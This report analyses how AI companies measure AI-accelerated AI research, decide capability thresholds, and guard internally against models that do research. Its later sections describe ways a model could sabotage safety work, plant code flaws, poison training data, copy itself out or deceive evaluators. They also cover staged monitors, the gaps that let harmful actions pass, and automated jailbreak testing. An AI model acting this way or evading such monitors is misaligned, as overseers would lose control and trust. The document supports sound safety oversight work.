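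The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set to roughly the median of the values colleagues found reasonable. The formula gives 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before and after they got agents.

Counting lines of code also overstates output if AI writes longer code than people do. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person, the middle of METR's wide range, then real output rose only 4.4 times and uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the rise in output per person from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, because AI already wrote most of the code at 2.5. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gave more weight to the problems with counting lines. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little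 value, real output rose only around 2.5 times, and the formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing so much from one number so early.

Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances research, but they may write more code because doing it with an agent is fun. A reader of Kwa's post described a related limit in product work, where a team can now test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. Because of these objections, the code figures alone cannot establish an uplift above 2, but the figures and the surveys together make it likely.

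### From uplift to progress

Research also needs computing power for experiments. A common way to combine the two is:

research output = L^a × C^(1−a)

L is labour, C is computing power for experiments, and a is how much labour matters. If AI makes labour 4 times more productive and computing power stays the same, output doubles when a is 0.5, since the square root of 4 is 2. When a is 0.3, output is multiplied by only about 1.5. There is no good measurement of a. Kwa uses an estimate of 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. With that value, an uplift of 2.8 gives about 1.8 times the research output.

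Estimating the speed-up in overall progress from research output takes a further conversion, because research mainly improves algorithms, while models also improve through larger training runs. If algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the overall speed-up is the average of 1 (for computing power) and the speed-up in algorithms.

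| Researcher uplift | Research output if a = 0.3 | Research output if a = 0.5 | Overall progress if a = 0.3 | Overall progress if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 40 times | 3 times | 6.3 times | 2 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's researchers could therefore have been right about their fourfold gain in March while the company was right that progress had not doubled. Kwa calculated that doubling research output takes an uplift of about 3.5 and compared this with Anthropic's threshold. But the threshold is a doubling of overall progress, which in this example requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. With Greenblatt's value for a, tripling the speed of algorithmic improvement takes an uplift of over 7.

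The formula probably overestimates output when labour productivity is very high. It sets no upper limit, which implies that infinitely fast researchers could get unlimited results from a fixed number of chips. In Amdahl's law, the time spent waiting for experiments limits output. If experiments take a third of the time, researchers' own work takes the rest, and a is 0.5, both methods give a doubling of output when labour is 4 times as productive. When labour is 100 times as productive, output is 2.9 times as high under Amdahl's law and 10 times as high under the formula. The true figure may lie between them, because better researchers can learn more from each experiment but still need to run experiments.

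These conversions exclude growth in computing power because they isolate the effect of AI, and Kwa finds that worrying. If a company's computing power rose eightfold over two years while uplift rose to 3.5, its total research effort would be about 5 times as large, but by Kwa's calculation the effect of AI would only just have reached the factor of two.

### Working backwards from progress

A company can also measure how fast its models are improving and then ask how much uplift would explain that rate. METR did this in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the calculation. METR took Anthropic's combined benchmark score, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older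 one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview in an otherwise steady trend, and an earlier Anthropic estimate had been about 1.7. A single jump no longer fits the data once the newer internal models are included. Including models from all developers instead lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

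Anthropic's numbers were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by just under a factor of two, and considered this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the Risk Report.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would require of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to produce the whole doubling. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused. If labour and computing power are equally important, the uplift to labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9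 times.

Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for ideas becoming harder to find. At double speed, ideas become harder to find more quickly, but the company still hires at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more every month to maintain that speed.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the figure of 10. The match is less impressive than it looks, since people tend to overestimate their own speed and Cotra calls the figure of 10, which depends above all on a, very uncertain. If a were 0.3, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take an uplift of about 39, far more than even the staff report. An uplift of 12 would then bring overall progress to only about 1.6 times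 the old pace. So if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, labour must matter a good deal in AI research, and waiting for chips slows the work less than many people assumed.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI began with general statements. *The Recursive Loop* recounts that in February 2026 the company described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its tests. That description doesn't show how much time the model saved.

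The company has since published the number of experiments each researcher runs and the kinds and amount of work its agents do. Its finding that agents do three days of work for every day a researcher does is more informative than a count of lines of code, but it describes something like parallel uplift. Even if an agent's day of work were as valuable as a person's, this would be like employing four times as many researchers, not making each of them four times as fast.

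Google has released figures on the length of the internal tasks its models can handle, but it does not seem to have published a staff survey, a count of code per engineer over time or anything like Anthropic's index. Google's threshold for acceleration depends on whether AI use has sped up its progress, and outsiders can't judge that from the length of tasks.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In October 2026, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a new report on how companies including OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI, and presented it as a rare look inside.

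Companies could make their figures easier to compare without revealing research secrets. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of research, and Anthropic rates its work on Epoch AI's levels of automation. If each company reported the level of automation it had reached in each phase, readers could see whether models were taking over the choice of research directions or only doing more of the coding.

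## How companies decide whether a threshold has been reached

In practice, a company's leaders decide whether it has reached a threshold. Tests, surveys and growth rates can support a range of answers, but the leaders have to choose yes or no, often while a finished model is waiting for release. Anthropic said confidently in February 2026 that it had not reached its threshold for automated R&D, and said the same with more hesitation in August. In November, OpenAI concluded that it had reached its own threshold, which is lower than Anthropic's.

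### Who makes the decision

Anthropic decides mainly through its Risk Reports. Under the July version of its policy, the company's own experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

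They then send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Normally neither has to agree, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends largely on what rivals are doing. For example, Anthropic might judge that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but that its own models add little to that risk because other companies' models are just as dangerous. Any company in a race can make that argument, so it is sensible not to let the executives alone judge it.

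A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D. If Anthropic is slow to make that determination, the public also hears later.

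If Anthropic finds that it has crossed the R&D threshold, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. The executives who make that finding therefore also decide whether this requirement applies. The Trust can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report. Employees provide some internal check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and staff can report suspected policy breaches anonymously.

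Anthropic also reviews a new model before its own staff use it widely. According to Mowshowitz, this review is much shorter, consists mostly of discussions among key people, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first allowed limited use of an internal model, called Model 2, in places with better controls. The decision to allow internal use matters a lot for automated R&D because a model can start speeding up research as soon as staff have it.

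At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, makes the first judgement. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts with automatic tests that take few resources to repeat. If a model scores above a preset mark, staff can follow up with "deep dives", such as work with outside experts. The group reviews the results and either concludes whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more evidence. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

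OpenAI can also treat a model as having reached a level without proof that it has. It did this in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. This makes doubtful cases easier to decide, because nobody has to claim certainty.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks, when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Internal bodies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, review the plan. They can also stop the release of a model that has reached a critical level, because one of them must first accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

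### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic's first Risk Report devoted five pages to automated R&D. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research in any key field. The company used AI R&D as an early proxy for the other fields. It therefore concluded that a catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely, and applied the same conclusion to its other models because they were weaker.

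| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Second internal set, including scaled-down versions of past projects | Scored 0.613, against a mark of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it met the replacement threshold |
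| Trend in model improvement | Fairly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

A score below 0.6 was meant to rule out that a model was as good as an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above 0.6, so the test could no longer rule this out. Most of the other tests were also too easy, which left the survey as the main evidence.

The survey asked staff whether the model, with better tools, could more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff thought it could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice the output.

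The productivity estimates arguably supported Anthropic's position better than the answers about replacement did. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, and algorithms contribute half of overall progress, doubling each researcher's output would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The highest estimate, an eightfold increase in output, would make it about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic did not use this reasoning, and instead argued that the risk was "very low" because the model's abilities were limited.

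### METR's objections

METR began reviewing the automated R&D section of Anthropic's Risk Report in March and published its conclusions in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence was not enough to establish this.

One problem, which METR found, was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Five of the 16 respondents had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 respondents said no after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

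The follow-up is a bigger concern than the one missing answer. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so this could only reduce the number of worried respondents. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

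The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months is a poor basis for calling a risk very low.

The wording may have pushed people in the same direction. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. But 15 noes prove little about a larger staff, because even if 18% of the staff disagreed, a random sample of 15 would contain no dissenters about one time in 20. METR was also sceptical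 that people can judge such questions accurately, because developers in its own trial had badly misjudged their speed.

The main gap in the argument was that Anthropic had looked for full automation, but research could speed up dramatically before that. A better survey would not have fixed this. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results while people still choose the direction. If choosing the direction were 5% of the work, research could go up to 20 times faster while the answer to the survey's question about replacement remained no.

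METR also wanted Anthropic to give an argument for its claim that AI R&D would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought the claim was probably right, but Anthropic had only asserted it.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any key field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. However, evidence from public use takes months to build up and does not exist for a model used only inside the company.

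### What Anthropic changed

METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In the second, METR dropped its objection to the miscount because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had not directly answered. It still objected to the survey's design and to the overlooked possibility of acceleration.

Anthropic's April revision of its threshold explicitly covered acceleration without full automation. METR had sent the company a draft list of disagreements eight days earlier, but the dates alone do not show that the list led to the revision.

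According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August Risk Report covered acceleration in robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons and other fields, instead of relying only on AI R&D as a proxy. Anthropic thus began to check its earlier assumption that the proxy was adequate. The evidence was thin. The estimate for robotics, a speed-up of about 10%, came from one interviewee. In biotechnology, Anthropic heard that physical bottlenecks still limited how much language models could help with development.

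### The August report

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic again judged that its models could not replace its whole research staff. In its new test, CoBench, a model has to find the root causes of problems that the company had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably handle. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

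Because Anthropic removed the easier problems, a score of 62.8% probably understates the share of the company's ordinary problems that Model 2 could diagnose. But people had already identified each problem and knew it had an answer, so a model could score 85% and still be bad at deciding what to investigate. Anthropic might then conclude from other evidence that the model was not good enough, as it did in February when Opus 4.6 passed the mark of 0.6.

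The judgement about acceleration was much closer. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, but less than twofold. The company was less definite in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Brinsa quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

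Anthropic publicly said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. An article on the investing site Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated R&D from very low in February to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment by the same step, but cited recent cybersecurity incidents for that change.

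Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning, so the risk can be low even if the company is close to the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic worries most about AI that keeps speeding up its own improvement until a year brings an effective scaleup of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ times. If an ordinary year brings a 9-fold scaleup, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, 10³ would be a little over three ordinary years of progress in one year, and 10¹⁰ would be about ten and a half.

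This is also how METR could agree in November that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe while finding it plausible that they had crossed the warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed much more about whether the models had crossed it than about how dangerous the models were.

An early warning is useful only if a company acts on it before being certain, and a false alarm should do much less harm than a missed one. This makes Anthropic's position awkward. It treats the threshold as crossed only once the company has determined that it was, and it reported a close and doubtful case as not crossing the threshold. Under its 2025 policy, a doubtful case would have counted as a crossing.

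METR later estimated the rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is close to one half. The chance would be much lower using METR's estimate of 1.4, which included other developers' models. The threshold also has conditions about causes and further acceleration, so the chance of meeting all of it is lower still. A yes-or-no finding doesn't show whether that chance is 5% or 45%.

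Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He thinks they will probably act on a model that seems dangerous even if it hasn't crossed a threshold. He argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model are good at finding reasons to discount it. Revising a threshold can be reasonable when its definition turns out to be wrong, and Anthropic had reasons for the change it made in July. But it narrowed the threshold one week before the date on which it assessed its models, which is bad timing if it wants outsiders to trust the result.

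### Findings since August

Anthropic reached similar conclusions in its system cards for newer models. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. On September 22, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI R&D but still "far from substituting" for those staff. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

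Claude Mythos 5.2 was released on November 9, and its system card includes a summary by METR (2026). METR found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI R&D, but thought it unlikely. The strongest public evidence was the model's performance on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

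METR had made these observations by September 23. On November 5, it published a much more detailed assessment of Anthropic, which found progress at about twice the old pace, and it refers readers to that assessment for a broader understanding. Both findings can be true, because a company can double its pace with models that still cannot do all the work. But someone who read only that the model probably could not automate research might wrongly conclude that little had changed since February.

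In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the card's treatment of automated R&D. Outsiders have little chance of settling the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in declaring a threshold met. In its November system card, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to reach that level. The word "publicly" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. OpenAI reported that its agents were doing three days of work for every day its researchers did, which fits the rating. But High requires that the model help every researcher as much as a good engineer would, and the figure is weaker evidence of that. The agents completed fewer than half of two- to four-hour research tasks without help,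 which is consistent with OpenAI's rating the model below Critical.

OpenAI judged that its models had reached its threshold, and Anthropic judged that its models had not, but the thresholds were different, so these answers do not mean that OpenAI's models are better at research. Anthropic had dropped its own lower threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. By August it would have struggled to rule out that its models had reached that level. Mowshowitz reports that a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers thought the models could fully replace junior employees within several months.

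Google found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro remained well below the alert threshold for machine-learning R&D on a set of engineering tasks. That result is too old to apply to Gemini 4, whose first safety report followed in October 2026. Google's figures on its internal work suggest that its models are far from automating a research team, since the tasks they handle with 80% reliability take a person only about nine minutes, by Naam's comparison. But those figures mainly help show whether the models have reached Google's automation level, not its acceleration level.

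### From ruling out a capability to weighing evidence

Companies used to rule out a danger by showing that a model failed a task any dangerous model should be able to do. They can no longer do this because models now score near the maximum on the tests.

Anthropic changed its approach with the policy it adopted in February 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under that policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the model's system card, describes an approach that focuses less on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

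METR's reviews of three successive models changed in a similar way. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task, such as which measures of success to focus on, and partly on signs that the model was roughly on trend.

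When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI R&D. METR had ten working days to run its own tests, which it used as a supplement. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 also drew on a questionnaire and an interview. An outside reviewer can set tasks and see whether a model fails them, but it has to ask the company how research there is going. Reviewers therefore depend more on the company as tests become less informative.

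Weighing mixed evidence has real advantages. A company can take account of things no test measures, such as how fast its models have improved, and one badly designed test no longer decides the result. A simple way to combine evidence is to start with the odds that progress has doubled and multiply:

new odds = old odds × strength of first evidence × strength of second evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if progress has doubled than if it has not. Suppose a company starts with a 25% chance that progress has doubled, or odds of 1 to 3. If its staff report large gains, and such reports are twice as likely when progress has doubled, the odds double to 2 to 3, or 40%. If benchmark scores have also risen, and such a rise is again twice as likely when progress has doubled, the odds double to 4 to 3, or 57%.

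The calculation works only if the second piece of evidence adds something new. The same gains on well-defined tasks may both impress staff and raise benchmark scores, in which case the company has partly counted one fact twice. If the scores add nothing to what the staff reported, the chance stays at 40%. No company has published the weights it gives to its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether double counting has made its estimate too high or too low.

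Mixed evidence also makes it easier for a company to reach the answer it prefers. With a test, a company can say in advance which score would change its mind. Anthropic's survey, trend lines and CoBench scores have no agreed weights, and METR could read the same private report as Anthropic and come closer to concluding that the threshold had been reached. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its estimate of the probability that it has crossed a threshold and the probability at which it would act. METR made a similar, smaller proposal when it asked Anthropic to let survey respondents give any percentage, or at least to offer them an option below 1%.

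Models themselves may produce bad evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI automates R&D, AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being good at deceiving people and hiding evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof at that stage. Claude already does some of this work. It led the research for Anthropic's automation index and rated the results, and the August Risk Report includes its review of the section on misalignment. Mowshowitz notes that the review raised a real concern, so the practice can be useful, but a company cannot use a model's approval as independent evidence that the model is safe.

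## Safeguards inside the company when models do the research

AI companies designed many of their precautions for release, when people outside the company can first misuse a model. A model that does research needs safeguards earlier, because the company uses it internally before release, and it may cause harm even if it is never released.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

A model that does research may pass its flaws on to its successor. It may also run the tests the company uses to decide whether its models are safe, and it often has access to valuable code and computing power. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned models also covers inadvertent sabotage, so a model can count as dangerous even if it has no plan to cause harm.

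Anthropic's February Risk Report examined eight ways sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe, six of which start inside the company. A model might do poor work across safety research, or undermine one safety project. It might leave hidden flaws in code for a later misaligned model to use, or corrupt the data that will train later models. It might also copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. In the other two, a model sabotages research at another AI developer or decisions in a government.

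People can steal an unreleased model or misuse it from inside the company, where staff often use tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and, as Webull reports, Anthropic's August Risk Report both describe small-scale cases of unwanted model behaviour in internal use that tests or staff at first missed.

### What Anthropic plans, and what it recommends to everyone

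Anthropic's policy sets out its own plans for the automated R&D threshold next to a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own plans are to:

- complete "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusual ways to protect models from the best-funded attackers
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and has AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from Claude's constitution (the public document on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave)
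- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test whether its auditing methods would catch a misaligned model
- get better at red-teaming, or attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, than all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme
- publish the results in Risk Reports, which at least one outside expert reviews.

The industry recommendations set a safety standard instead of a list of projects. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, including its chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other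 reason.

Anthropic could complete its entire plan and still be unable to make this argument. For example, complete logs might show that an executive had bypassed a control, but they wouldn't prevent it. The company does not promise to meet the industry standard on its own, because if a careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards, less careful ones would continue and set the pace of development. This reasoning is more convincing for security measures that slow down all research than for limits on what a chief executive can do, which would probably slow research very little.

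### RAND's security levels

Anthropic thinks the industry standard would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024 for protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Each level describes the attackers a company should usually be able to stop.

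| RAND level | Attackers the company should usually stop | AI R&D thresholds that call for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | None |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Google, acceleration |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in routine operations | Google, automation; Anthropic's industry recommendation |
| 5 | The most capable states, in operations they give top priority | None |

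Level 4 may be too low for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, because a rival state might well make stealing it a top priority. But companies may be unable to meet a higher standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's February changes, cites RAND's finding that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies.

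### The state of Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic sets target dates for much of its plan in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the items as public goals on which it will grade itself, and says they are not hard commitments. The table combines the roadmap of October 19, 2026 with *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Target date | State on October 19, 2026 |
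|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Complete as of July 8 |
| Two security moonshots | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Red-teaming that matches the bug bounties | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |
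| Automated investigation of attacks by users | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Better security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Proposal on outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | New |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New |

Red-teaming is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and compared it with the bug bounties the company ran between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight questions about biological weapons with each of three generations of the classifiers that block dangerous answers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human participants had weeks or months. But the test concerned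 outsiders who want dangerous information, so it does not show whether Anthropic would notice a model sabotaging research.

One of the moonshots was a small imitation of Anthropic's research environment under extreme security. The company mostly measured how much the restrictions would slow its work and gave less attention to physical security. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October, it was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

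The other moonshot, now called inference verification, lets the company check which weights produced a given output. If an attacker secretly modified a model, its outputs would no longer match the original weights. Anthropic has a prototype running on its production systems and now signs all the text that passes between its models internally. Verification cannot show that the original model was safe, but it protects the other safeguards, because testing one model is of little use if a different one is doing the work.

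Anthropic retired the constitution goal after meeting only part of it. It had kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it, but had challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It also had a sample of its training data and rewards checked for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews were missing. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the check was meant to find conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result could not rule out subtler problems.

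Alignment assessments are still part of Anthropic's plan for the R&D threshold, but they no longer have a target date. Under the retired goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could permit temporary internal use of a model before its assessment was finished, and usually would, as long as the assessment followed within a reasonable time. During that time, a model that does research could already be working on its successor.

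Timing is a bigger problem for the roadmap as a whole. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will reach the R&D threshold as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its main security goal is not due until July 2027. METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its models of July 15, 2026. If so, the target date for complete logs is five and a half months too late, and the one for security is almost a year too late.

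A company can also change its goals. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. Anthropic announced the delay publicly, and it may have been the right choice. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that little in the policy binds the company, which promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

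### Oversight and computing power at Anthropic

In September 2026, along with its index of how much research Claude leads, Anthropic introduced a measure of how well it oversees its AI agents. The company defines this as its ability to oversee the actions that agents take on its systems and to intervene in them. Both parts matter, because a log that someone reads the next day does not stop anything. A simple way to combine them is:

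share of harmful actions stopped = share monitored × share detected × share stopped in time

If a company monitors 95% of its agents' actions, detects 90% of the harmful ones among them and stops 80% of those in time, it stops about 68% of harmful actions. If it published only the 95% figure, its oversight would seem much better than it is. The calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work.

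Anthropic also published estimates of how it divides the computing power it uses for AI R&D. Between July 13 and 20, safety work used about 6% and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Agents can do safety research too, so the two figures may overlap. Both are shares of R&D computing power, not of the company's total computing power or budget.

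A single week may not be typical, since one large training run can change the proportions. The 6% also probably understates how much effort goes into safety, because improving capabilities takes enormous training runs, while a safety researcher may spend weeks studying a finished model on a few chips. But this difference will justify a small share less well as agents take over more research, because how much safety research a company can do will then depend more on how many chips its safety agents get.

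The figure also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to be honest about its mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run on their chips, with its purpose, model and data, and classify each one as capabilities research or something else. Auditors could then check the classification. Without such rules, Anthropic's 6% is hard to compare with another company's figure, or with Anthropic's own figure a year later if the definition changes.

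### How OpenAI contains and monitors its models

The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to protect GPT-6.2 Astra with security controls that meet its High standard, because the model is rated High for self-improvement. On August 18, OpenAI announced its most detailed new safeguards, along with a temporary pause in some of its training. The safeguards came from concerns about cyberattacks, but they also apply to models that do research.

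OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It has separated risky jobs from the internet and designed the controls so that a single breach is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access rights, and begun using its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and in August many jobs involving Astra had not yet moved.

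OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

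An invented example shows why the stages are necessary. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions produces about 10,000 flags, too many for people to read. If the investigators recognise all 9 harmful actions and pass on one in a thousand of the false flags, people receive about 19 alerts. But the later stages can only reduce false alarms, because nobody investigates the harmful action that the detector missed.

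OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do, so the activity could continue for an hour. That leaves people little time to investigate, while an agent that finishes tasks several times faster than a person could do a lot in that hour.

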